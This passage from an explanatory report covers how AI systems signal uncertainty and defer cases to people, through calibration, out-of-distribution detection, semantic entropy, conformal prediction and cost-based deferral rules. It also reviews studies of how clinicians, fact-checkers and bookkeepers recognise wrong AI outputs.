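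But an unfamiliar case with the same raw scores also gets 82%, even if the model's true chance of being right is 55%. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), the method only partly reduced one language model's overconfidence on out-of-range data. Training a model to give calibrated confidence seems to work better. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that such training helped on question sets unlike the training data, though noticeable errors remained.

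### Distance from the training data

A second signal ignores the output and measures how unusual the input is. The model first turns the input into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar inputs. Engineers compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the embeddings of the training data. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new embedding z is then:

d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

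The covariance matrix adjusts for how much each number normally varies and which numbers vary together. Suppose the only two numbers are an invoice's total and its tax, which have a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above the mean, d² is about 1. If the total is one standard deviation above the mean and the tax is one below, d² is 20, although neither figure is unusual alone. The system defers when the distance exceeds a cutoff, such as the value that 99% of familiar cases fall below.

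According to *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025), systems can flag unfamiliar inputs that differ greatly from the training data but often miss those that are close to it in meaning. A common method for text averages the embeddings of all the words in a document, so one unusual clause in a 40-page contract may hardly change the average. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that familiar and unfamiliar texts can have the same average.

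A detector that works on one kind of unfamiliar input may fail on another. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested detectors on altered recordings of brain activity. Mahalanobis distance beat the other methods on three kinds of alteration, including shuffled channels, but did worse than chance when a filter had removed the low frequencies. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) cites a large benchmark in which no method was best on every dataset. An accounts office should therefore test a detector on the handwritten and foreign documents it expects to receive. Even then, the detector will miss concept shift if the inputs look the same.

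### Disagreement between repeated answers

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Semantic entropy measures how much these answers differ in meaning. The system asks the question several times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and computes

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If all the answers agree, H is zero.

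Asking a model the same question several times can reveal doubt that its word-by-word probabilities hide. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model answered D to a multiple-choice question with almost total confidence in the text it produced. The right answer was B. Five repeated attempts gave D, A, B, D and C. D's share was therefore 0.4 and the other three answers had 0.2 each, which gives an entropy of 1.92 bits. The maximum, if all five answers had been different, is 2.32 bits.

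Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, used a version of this signal to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. On school maths problems, a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one about 87% of the time. The signal did equally well on a set of artificial sums, but so did a rule based only on the number of digits and operations. Anyone planning to pay for ten answers per case should first check whether a cheap rule, such as "defer all handwritten documents", is enough.

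The signal fails when a model repeats the same mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 15 extra answers to each question and separated the errors that a model made every time from those that varied. On science questions, semantic entropy detected one model's varying errors well, with an area under the curve of 0.88, but scored 0.46 on its consistent errors, slightly worse than guessing. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many consistent ones or slightly more. GPT-6.2 Astra's results in Kelly and colleagues' test fit this pattern, since nearly all its mistakes were on questions it got wrong every time.

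Consistent errors are common where training data contain a widespread mistake. On questions about popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy scored only 0.58. Reasoning also makes errors more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched step-by-step reasoning on and off in the same models. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to a maths problem matched rose from 38% to 51% in the smaller model, and it rose in all ten comparisons. Reasoning made errors rarer, so it was still worth using, but comparing repeated answers exposes fewer of the remaining errors.

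A second model can help detect errors that the first makes consistently. In Tan and colleagues' study, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one model consistently got wrong. Adding information from a second model's internal activity raised detection of consistent errors in all of the study's tests. A second model is unlikely to help when a question depends on a new accounting rule that neither model has been given.

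### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and controls how often the set contains the right answer. Suppose an accounts office wants the set to contain the correct account for an invoice at least 90% of the time, and has 99 past invoices that were not used in training and whose correct accounts it knows.

1. For each past invoice, the system computes a score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct account. A high score means the model did badly.
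2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold q.
3. For a new invoice, it includes every account whose own score, 1 − p, is no higher than q.

In general, with n past cases and a permitted failure rate α, q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method works because, if the new invoice is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

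If q is 0.7, the set contains every account with a probability of at least 30%. An electricity bill with a 95% probability for utilities has only that account in its set, so the system can process it. A receipt with 45% for travel and 40% for entertainment has both accounts in its set, so it goes to the bookkeeper.

The guarantee assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. An out-of-range case breaks this assumption. If the model puts 97% on the wrong account for a foreign receipt, the set contains only that account and the bookkeeper never sees the receipt. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, propose giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. On a broad set of exam questions, this brought the sets closer to the target when the subject changed. The method needs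 a batch of new cases, though not their answers, and it can do little if no past case is similar.

The guarantee can also fail when the cases stay the same but the model's settings change. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models on hard multiple-choice questions, aiming for sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time. When the models ran with the same settings as during calibration, the sets contained it 90.2% of the time. When the settings differed, the average was 63.9% and the worst result was 50.8%. The settings were the temperature and the precision of the model's stored weights, which an IT department might reduce just to save memory.

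Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average. If 90% of invoices are domestic and the rest are foreign, sets that succeed for 95% of domestic invoices but only 45% of foreign ones still have an overall success rate of 90%.

### Turning a signal into a deferral rule

A system that defers some cases can be described by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. (In conformal prediction, "coverage" means how often the prediction sets contain the right answer.) Suppose a model would get 76 of 1,000 invoices wrong if it answered them all. It defers 200 invoices, including 60 that it would have got wrong, and answers the other 800 with 16 errors. Its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%.

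Selective risk excludes errors on the deferred cases. If the bookkeeper gets 10% of the 200 wrong, that adds 20 errors, bringing the office's total to 36, or 3.6%. A supplier who quotes only the 2% is giving the error rate for the easier cases.

The best threshold depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that the model is right, h the reviewer's error rate, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. Accepting the model's answer has an expected cost of (1 − p)E. Deferring costs R + hE. The system should therefore defer when (1 − p)E > R + hE, or

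p < 1 − h − R/E

Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 5, and the reviewer errs 10% of the time. Deferring to the reviewer then has an expected cost of 5 + 0.10 × 100 = 15, so the system should defer when the model's chance of being right is below 0.85. If a review cost 20, the threshold would fall to 0.70, and more of the model's errors would go unreviewed.

The rule depends on the true chance of being right, but the system has only an estimate. Suppose the model gives an unfamiliar receipt a score of 0.95 when the true chance is 0.55. The system calculates an expected cost of 5 for accepting the answer, so it accepts. The true expected cost is 45, three times the cost of deferring, but the case never reaches a person. Raising the threshold above 0.95 would send this receipt to a person, but also many ordinary invoices that the model handles well. A better remedy is to defer when either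 the confidence is low or the distance from the training data is high. That would catch this receipt if the distance detector flags it as unusual.

Deferral also helps only if the reviewer can do better than the model. If the bookkeeper would get half of such receipts wrong, sending one over costs 5 + 50 = 55, which is more than accepting the model's answer. Pishehvar and colleagues found the same problem when a model deferred to a larger one. On questions about obscure facts, deferring helped little because both models lacked the knowledge.

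### What clinicians did when the AI deferred

Researchers often estimate the benefit of deferral by simulation. They record the decisions that people and a model make independently, then replace the model's answer with the person's whenever the model would have deferred. This assumes that people decide deferred cases as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states.

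The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, drawn from a set of 45 cases. Common causes of the condition include pneumonia (treated with antibiotics), heart failure (diuretics) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (steroids). Some patients have more than one of these, and others have none. The clinicians made three separate treatment decisions for each patient, using the history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

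Each clinician first judged three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions and 134 to use a version that replaced predictions likely to be wrong with the message "the model defers to you". This version still showed the other predictions for the same patient. Before starting, the clinicians using this version had to confirm they understood that a deferral was not an opinion about whether the patient had the condition.

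The deferral mechanism was much better than any real one could be, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They chose 28 of the 135 predictions, and the AI was right on only about 10% of those 28. The table gives the results for those 28 decisions.

| | Treatment decisions correct | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
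| **Clinician alone** | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| **Wrong AI advice shown** | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| **AI defers** | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 points, to 50%. With deferral, accuracy was 55%, and the difference from their unaided accuracy was not statistically significant. The researchers compared each AI condition only with the unaided one, so they did not directly test whether deferral led to better accuracy than wrong advice.

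Deferral had a clearer effect on the type of error. It brought unneeded treatments back to about the unaided level, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, significantly more than the 31% they missed alone. Hiding the wrong advice was no better than showing it at preventing missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure, missing a treatment may be more harmful than giving an unnecessary one.

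The study offers two possible explanations. Clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the instructions. They may also have given too much weight to the conditions whose predictions they could see, since those came to mind more easily. For example, a clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and a blank for pneumonia may treat the heart failure without checking for pneumonia. The study's results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

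The effect seemed to depend on experience with decision-support software. Under deferral, missed treatments rose from 35% to 37% among clinicians who had used such software at work, and from 30% to 43% among the rest. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. The study was also an online survey that offered a $50 gift card and always presented the unaided cases first. Clinicians treating real patients might be more careful or more hurried.

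### Dividing the work in fact-checking

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated August 2026) reports a different experiment, on which cases should go to people at all. Members of the public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, gave each statement a probability of being true, so a score of 0.05 was as confident as one of 0.95. The researchers adjusted the scores to match how often such statements were true in their database.

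In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw the AI's score every time. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% the AI would have gotten right alone. But when the AI's score was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than chance. When the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than if they had accepted the AI's answer, mainly because they overestimated the value of their own information.

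The researchers therefore recommended letting the AI decide statements with scores below 0.33 or above 0.69, and sending the rest to people along with the score. This is the deferral rule above with no penalty for review, so a case goes to a person when the person, with the AI's help, is more likely to be right than the AI alone. In the second stage, new participants tried this policy and four others. The table also includes the AI working alone.

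| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No score for the statement | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | The AI's score | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three rounded scores | 72.5% |
| The AI decides everything | – | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Only the average score of the cases sent to people | 74.7% |
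| The AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's score | 74.9% |

Both ways of splitting the work did better than people or the AI alone, though the gain over the AI was under two points. Splitting the work also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's score on the uncertain cases made almost no difference, so the benefit came from assigning each case to the better decision-maker.

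In other kinds of work, it may be better to hide an uncertain score. Interviewed by Krass (2025) for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring described an experiment in which radiologists did worse when they saw an uncertain AI score than when they had no AI. They seemed to treat the score as independent evidence, although the AI had examined the same X-ray.

A better model needs to send fewer cases to people. Using the human results from 2024, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the best division of work between people and GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with access to web search. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy sent 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and raised accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. A firm that had to pay its fact-checkers might reasonably decide that this gain was not worth the cost. Some of the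 remaining errors were in the database. When the researchers checked 20 of the model's supposed mistakes, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

The cutoffs of 0.33 and 0.69 are not safe to copy elsewhere, because they depend on how well these participants did on these statements and on counting both kinds of error as equally bad. They also require calibrated scores. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated theirs on the same database they used for the experiment, so they did not test the split on a sudden shift in the data. They suggest recalibrating when the data change slowly, but this requires correct answers for the new cases. Until those answers are available, an out-of-range statement with a misleading score of 0.95 is handled automatically.

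### Whether deferral is a neutral safety measure

When a system defers, it gives no advice and leaves the decision to a person. Jabbour and colleagues' results are good evidence that deferral is still not neutral, but how harmful it looks depends on what it is compared with. Compared with showing wrong advice, deferral prevented 14 unneeded treatments per 100 decisions where no treatment was needed, and added one missed treatment per 100 where treatment was needed. Compared with no AI, it added 11 missed treatments per 100 decisions where treatment was needed and prevented no unneeded ones. Neither comparison includes the benefit of the correct predictions the system still showed, so a hospital could do better overall with a deferring system than without one.

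The rule above treats the reviewer's error rate h as fixed, but in these results it was 38% without AI and 45% when the AI deferred. With an error cost of 100 and a review cost of 5, using the higher rate would lower the threshold from 0.57 to 0.50. If these estimates are right, a system designed around reviewers' unaided performance would defer too often.

The fact-checking experiment is more reassuring. When people received only the uncertain statements, with no individual scores, the system's accuracy was 74.7%, close to the 74.8% the researchers had predicted from the first stage. Jabbour and colleagues also cite an earlier conservation study in which deferral reduced the harm from wrong AI advice. In both studies, a person made one decision per case, with no other predictions on the screen to distract from the missing one. The danger may therefore be greatest when a system answers some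 parts of a case and leaves others blank, as many medical tools would.

If so, an organisation could hide all the AI's predictions for a case until the reviewer has judged the deferred part, though none of these studies tested that design. Warning reviewers in advance is probably not enough, since every clinician in the deferral group had confirmed what the message meant and the group still missed more treatments. Any trial of deferral should count missed and unneeded interventions separately, because overall accuracy can improve while the more dangerous error becomes more common.

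Deferral can also change how people treat the cases the system answers. In the invoice example, the model is right on 92.4% of all cases but on 98% of those it does not defer. A bookkeeper who learns this has good reason to check the answered cases less carefully, and these include the foreign receipt with a score of 0.95.

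## How people recognise a wrong output

When the invoice model assigns a foreign receipt to the wrong account with a confidence score of 0.95, no warning appears, and only the bookkeeper is left to catch the error. To do so, the bookkeeper needs a cue, meaning any information that tends to differ between right and wrong outputs. The cue must be available, and the bookkeeper must notice it and know what it means.

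Suppose a foreign tax number on the receipt would reveal the error. If the software displays the receipt in 90% of such cases, the bookkeeper looks at the number in 70% of those, and understands it in 80% of those, then the bookkeeper catches about half of the errors (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 50%). Perfect training in foreign tax rules would raise this only to 63%, because the software would still not display some receipts and the bookkeeper would still overlook the number on others.

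### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from background noise, to the reviewer's task of spotting errors. Challenging a wrong output is a hit, and accepting one is a miss, which is a form of over-reliance. Challenging a right output is a false alarm, which is a form of under-reliance. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer challenges, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs challenged.

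In this theory, the reviewer combines all the cues into a single impression of how suspicious an output looks. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look fine, and some right outputs look odd. Sensitivity is how far apart right and wrong outputs are in average suspiciousness, relative to the spread within each group, and it depends on the cues and the reviewer's knowledge. The decision threshold is how suspicious an output must look before the reviewer challenges it.

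If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, researchers can calculate sensitivity (d′) and the position of the threshold (c) from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. A reviewer with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a sensitivity of 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.2. This reviewer's c is 0.56, and a positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to challenge. A reviewer who cannot tell right from wrong outputs has a sensitivity of zero.

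When reviewers lower their threshold for calling an output wrong, they catch more errors but also flag more correct outputs. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore produce more challenges without improving their judgment. Accuracy alone can hide this. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which tested an AI model on building damage, points out that a low threshold can raise accuracy on a test with many severe cases even if the model gets no better, or gets worse, at telling cases apart. The same would apply to a test of reviewers that contained far more errors than their normal work.

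Better displays can also change how often people accept advice without improving their ability to spot errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that used several kinds of data. When participants saw only the overall advice, they relied on it appropriately 61.8% of the time, accepting right advice or overriding wrong advice. This rose to 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each kind of data. The gain came from accepting right advice more often, with no detectable change in how often they corrected wrong advice. An override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one. Such a display helps when most of the advice is right, which is less safe to assume outside the training range.

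### Why the threshold should fall when the cases change

Suppose the reviewer with a 70% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate checks 1,000 outputs, of which 2% are wrong. The reviewer catches 14 errors, misses 6 and challenges 49 correct outputs. Then the firm takes on foreign suppliers, and the share of wrong outputs rises to 20%. If both of the reviewer's rates stay the same, the reviewer catches 140 errors in the next 1,000 outputs, misses 60 and challenges 40 correct outputs. Ten times as many errors get through, and about 7% of the outputs that the reviewer accepts are now wrong, up from 0.6%.

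Whether this calls for a lower threshold depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a needless challenge. Suppose it is 15 times as bad. As with deferral, the reviewer should pick the option with the lower expected harm, which means challenging an output whenever its chance p of being wrong satisfies 15p > 1 − p, or p > 1/16 (about 6%).

Some receipts look just suspicious enough for this reviewer to challenge. With the rates above, that degree of suspicion is 3.4 times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones. By Bayes' theorem, such a receipt has a 6% chance of being wrong when 2% of outputs are wrong, so the reviewer's threshold is about right. When 20% of outputs are wrong, the same receipt has a 46% chance of being wrong, and many less suspicious ones are also well above 6%. Even an output with no cue either way then has a 20% chance of being wrong, so the reviewer should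 challenge every output that lacks some sign of being right.

If π is the share of outputs that are wrong and k is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, the best threshold is

c = ln[(1 − π) / (kπ)] / d′

With k = 15, this threshold is 0.55 when 2% of outputs are wrong, which is almost exactly the reviewer's usual threshold, and −0.61 when 20% are wrong. At the lower threshold, the reviewer catches about 95% of wrong outputs and challenges about 32% of correct ones. The table shows the results per 1,000 outputs, counting each needless challenge as a loss of 1.

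| Outputs wrong | Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right outputs challenged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2%** | Usual | 14 | 6 | 49 | 139 |
| **2%** | Lower | 19 | 1 | 311 | 326 |
| **20%** | Usual | 140 | 60 | 40 | 940 |
| **20%** | Lower | 191 | 9 | 254 | 389 |

The lower threshold more than halves the cost on the new cases but more than doubles it on the old ones. Using it all the time is therefore a poor policy, and the reviewer needs to notice when the cases have changed. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the reviewer can tell correct outputs from wrong ones as well on foreign receipts as on domestic ones.

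People don't seem to adjust well on their own when a case falls outside an AI's training data. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, participants corrected an AI's numerical predictions on familiar and out-of-range cases. They should have made larger corrections on the out-of-range cases, but their corrections were too similar across the two. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind of case. A warning that a case had values outside the training data reduced this distance by 35%, a message confirming that the values were familiar reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. Labelling cases therefore helps, but about half the distance remained even with both messages, which suggests that labels alone aren't enough.

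Reviewers could also notice the change in their own record of challenges. In the example, challenges rise from 63 to 180 per 1,000 outputs, and the share that are justified rises from 22% to 78%. A reviewer can see that they are making more challenges, but learns that a larger share are justified only if someone reports the outcomes.

### Cues to look for

The strongest cue that an output is wrong is usually a conflict with independent evidence. If a model that classifies invoices assigns a payment to travel, but the purchase order is for printer parts, one of them is wrong. The evidence must come from somewhere other than the AI's input, such as a phone call to the supplier, because someone who rechecks the same blurred photograph of an invoice may misread it in the same way.

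Some outputs break a rule of the field. For example, an invoice total might differ from the sum of its lines, or a hospital record might show a discharge date before the admission date. These rules are quick to check, and ordinary software can do much of the checking. But an output can satisfy every rule and still be wrong, as when the model picks a valid but incorrect account.

Other cues concern the circumstances in which people use the model. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* has a checklist of these cues for hospitals, with 14 questions in three groups.

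| Area | What to ask |
|---|---|
| **Technology** | Are there new devices for collecting data, new ways of recording it, or new software that the model depends on? |
| **Population and setting** | Are there new kinds of patients, a new type of clinic, new treatments, a change in how common a disease is, a seasonal effect or a new disease? |
| **Behaviour** | Have payment incentives, patients' habits, clinical practice or the definitions of disorders changed? Has the AI changed how clinicians work? |

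Changes in treatment, payment and patient behaviour can be hard to connect with an AI system. Statins, which lower cholesterol, made older models of heart risk inaccurate because those models were built on data from patients who mostly did not take them. When American hospitals received different payments for sepsis than for other causes of death, doctors recorded sepsis more often. After a celebrity announces a diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms may ask for the same test. In each case, the data entering a model can look normal.

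Finlayson and colleagues ask front-line clinicians to report patients unlike those their service usually sees, such as visitors from another country. They also ask clinicians to report when a model starts to overestimate or underestimate risk in a particular season, or when its outputs seem less sensible in an outpatient clinic than on a ward. In an accounts office, the equivalent might be a new phone app for photographing receipts, a takeover that brings in foreign suppliers, or a change in tax law.

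A "yes" to one of the checklist's questions is a reason to expect more errors and to challenge outputs on weaker grounds, but it does not show whether a particular output is wrong. The checklist is also expert advice rather than a tested procedure, and front-line staff cannot see some of the changes it covers. For example, a routine update to a hospital's record system can alter the definition of a variable, and a doctor may learn of this only when the model starts to behave oddly.

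### What fluent prose hides

People often judge a report partly by how it reads. A language model can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, so good grammar, a confident tone and plenty of detail are weak evidence that its answer is true.

Explanations can make wrong outputs harder to recognise. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested how people used a language model's answers with and without explanations and sources. When the model was wrong, participants who saw neither gave the right answer in 21.8% of cases. The figure was lower, at 17.2%, when the model added an explanation, and higher, at 31.8%, when it provided sources instead. With both, it was 23.1%, so the explanation seems to have undone most of the benefit of the sources.

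Sources help because they give the reader something to check outside the model's text. Participants with sources spent longer on the questions, especially when the model's answer was wrong, but they still failed to correct wrong answers more than two-thirds of the time. When the model is much more accurate than its users, giving them sources alone can also lower overall accuracy compared with giving them sources and an explanation, because they reject more correct answers.

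Even when an output is fluently written, a reviewer can find conflicts with independent evidence by opening the source or consulting another record. Broken rules are also detectable, but they are harder to see in a paragraph than in a table. For example, a hurried reader may miss the impossible date in a summary where a contract "runs until 31 June". Changed circumstances are the warning sign least affected by fluent writing, because a new tax law is a reason for suspicion however well the model writes.

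A contradiction within an answer, or between two answers to the same question, is a useful sign of error. Consistency is only weak evidence that an answer is right, because leading models often repeat their mistakes. Questioning the model about its answer is also unreliable, because its defence of a wrong answer is not independent evidence for that answer. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites evidence that conversation can lead to more appropriate reliance than a fixed explanation, but also evidence that it can cause over-reliance when the AI is wrong.

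Knowing all this may not help much in practice. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) distinguish between knowing that language models invent facts and catching an invented fact in one's own work under time pressure. They cite a review of 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which tested what people could do. Most scales ask people to rate their own skill, which is a poor substitute for measuring hit and false-alarm rates.

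### The cost of checking

Even a good cue is useless if nobody has time to look for it. Suppose a check costs v and finds a share s of errors, and a missed error costs E. If the chance that an output is wrong is p, the check is worth making when

p · s · E > v

This leaves out the cost of false alarms. With E = 100 and s = 0.7, a check is worth up to 1.4 on domestic invoices, where 2% of outputs are wrong, and up to 14 on foreign ones, where 20% are. If redoing the bookkeeper's work costs 10, it is worthwhile only on foreign invoices. A quick comparison with the purchase order that costs 1 and finds as many errors is worthwhile on both.

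The best checks take much less effort than redoing the task. For example, following a proposed route through a maze is easier than finding one. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) cites a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations that made the AI's answer easy to verify reduced over-reliance on the AI in the more difficult mazes.

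Many decisions have no shortcut for recognising a wrong output. Zhang and colleagues asked 200 people to guess a person's profession from a short biography, choosing from teacher, professor, physician, surgeon and psychologist. An AI suggested an answer, and 97 of the participants also saw the words that had most influenced its suggestion highlighted. The researchers measured over-reliance using 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified and for which most people in an earlier test had disagreed with its answer.

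The researchers defined difficulty by how much participants disagreed when they had no AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8. The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. A biography would score 0.2 if 84% of participants chose the same answer, and 0.6 if 52% did.

The highlights reduced over-reliance on the AI for easy biographies, but the effect disappeared as difficulty rose, and for the hardest biographies the highlights may have increased over-reliance. This may be because the highlights show only why the AI chose an answer. Highlighting "patients" explains why the AI guessed "physician", but it doesn't help a reader tell whether the person is a surgeon. In the maze, by contrast, the reader could confirm the answer without already knowing it. Highlighting is therefore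 likely to help reviewers least on cases outside their competence.

### An early test with out-of-range cases

Liu and colleagues used three datasets to test directly whether people are better at spotting an AI's mistakes outside its training range. In ICPSR, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, and in COMPAS, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In BIOS, they guessed people's professions from biographies, choosing from five options that Zhang and colleagues later adopted.

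The researchers created out-of-range cases by training simple models on only part of each dataset. They trained the ICPSR model on defendants aged 25 or over, the COMPAS model on defendants aged 26 or over, and the BIOS model on biographies of at least 281 characters, so younger defendants and shorter biographies were out of range. They chose these cutoffs to make the AI's accuracy drop as much as possible.

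For each dataset, 1,296 online workers took part, divided equally among six conditions. Each person judged ten in-range and ten out-of-range cases. In half of the conditions, participants saw the AI's predictions during the test. The table gives the accuracy of people who had no help and of the AI on the same cases.

| Dataset | People, in range | AI, in range | People, out of range | AI, out of range |
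|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ICPSR** | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| **COMPAS** | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| **BIOS** | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On in-range cases, people working with AI did worse than the AI alone on all three datasets. On out-of-range cases the gap was smaller, but people never did significantly better than the AI. The gap could have shrunk only because the AI did worse on those cases, so the researchers also looked at how often people agreed with its wrong predictions.

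Participants agreed with wrong predictions less often on out-of-range cases in all six conditions in ICPSR and in three conditions in COMPAS. In BIOS there was mostly no difference. Liu and colleagues take the results on defendants as a sign that people may be better at spotting AI mistakes on out-of-range cases.

In five of the six ICPSR conditions, participants agreed less often with right predictions as well as wrong ones when cases were out of range. A lower threshold for rejecting predictions would produce this pattern without any better ability to spot errors. Lowering it may still have been sensible, because the AI was right on only 55% of the out-of-range cases.

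The other reason is that "agreement" in this study includes people who gave the same answer as the AI without seeing its prediction for the case. On out-of-range cases, participants agreed significantly more with right predictions than with wrong ones in three ICPSR conditions and four COMPAS conditions. In each dataset, only one of those conditions showed participants the predictions. The results are good evidence that people and AI make different mistakes about young defendants, but weaker evidence that people recognise an AI's mistake when they see its prediction.

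The researchers also tested interactive explanations, which let participants change a defendant's age or criminal record, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. On the two defendant datasets, people found these more useful than fixed highlights, but they did not improve accuracy or reduce over-reliance on any of the datasets. In ICPSR, people who had the interactive version throughout agreed with wrong predictions more than any other group. People who had used it were also more likely to name age and type of offence among the features that influenced them most, and in COMPAS, race and sex.

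Interactive explanations show how a model behaves, but to find a fault, a reviewer must know how a sensible model would behave. In the pilot sessions, participants tended to reject predictions when the explanation contradicted their intuition. One did so because the AI treated a drug offence, which the participant considered minor, as a sign that the defendant would break the terms of release. This method is only as reliable as the reviewer's intuition, and unaided participants were right about only 56% of out-of-range ICPSR defendants. These participants were lay people, so judges might do better.

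### When unfamiliar cases lead to more reliance

By contrast, according to Zhang and colleagues, an experiment by Chiang and Yin found that people relied on an AI more in out-of-range cases because they thought they themselves performed worse on those cases.

The two studies may be compatible. In BIOS, participants agreed with the AI slightly more often on the short, out-of-range biographies, although the difference was usually under two percentage points and significant in only one condition. Liu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI because the text was too short for them to decide confidently. If so, reliance depends on how hard a case feels to the reviewer, whether or not it is hard for the AI. People may have felt as able to judge a 20-year-old defendant as a 40-year-old, which would explain why they did not rely on the AI more.

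Other research supports parts of this explanation. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) notes that people tend to think they are worse than others at difficult tasks, and its experiments suggest this may be especially true when the other is an AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national-security decisions, people who were more confident in their own ability after practice rounds were less likely to rely on decision aids. But Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Cao and Huang in which people looked at the AI's recommendation for longer on harder decisions without following it more.

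An AI can also influence how confident a reviewer feels. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' confidence in their own judgment moved towards the AI's stated confidence over a series of decisions, while their accuracy did not change significantly. Immediate feedback on their answers weakened the effect. An AI that is overconfident about unfamiliar cases could therefore make a reviewer feel surer than the evidence justifies.

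Reliance can also carry over from easy cases to others. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) studied how people decide whether to rely on a model when they have little information about its accuracy. One shortcut people likely use is checking whether the model agrees with them on decisions they feel sure about. A bookkeeper who has agreed with the invoice model on hundreds of electricity bills may conclude that it is reliable, but that agreement is no evidence that it reads handwritten receipts correctly.

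People also seem to expect an AI to do well on tasks they find easy. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), participants found an image classification task easy, and those who had no explanation predicted that an AI would classify the image correctly in 73% of trials. A bookkeeper who can easily read a foreign receipt may therefore assume that the model read it correctly, and miss an error that would have been easy to catch by checking.

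Neither experiment seems to have been closely replicated with language models. One obstacle is that researchers can rarely tell which questions are outside a commercial model's training range. The nearest recent evidence is *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), which combined human and AI judgments with a formula. The researchers fitted the formula on some topics and tested it on one they had left out. It worked about as well as before on some new topics and worse on others, and the relation between human and AI judgments changed in ways that were hard to predict. Because a formula combined the judgments, the study cannot show how people react when they see a wrong output. But it suggests that an office should measure its reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates separately on foreign receipts, even if it already knows how well they check domestic invoices.

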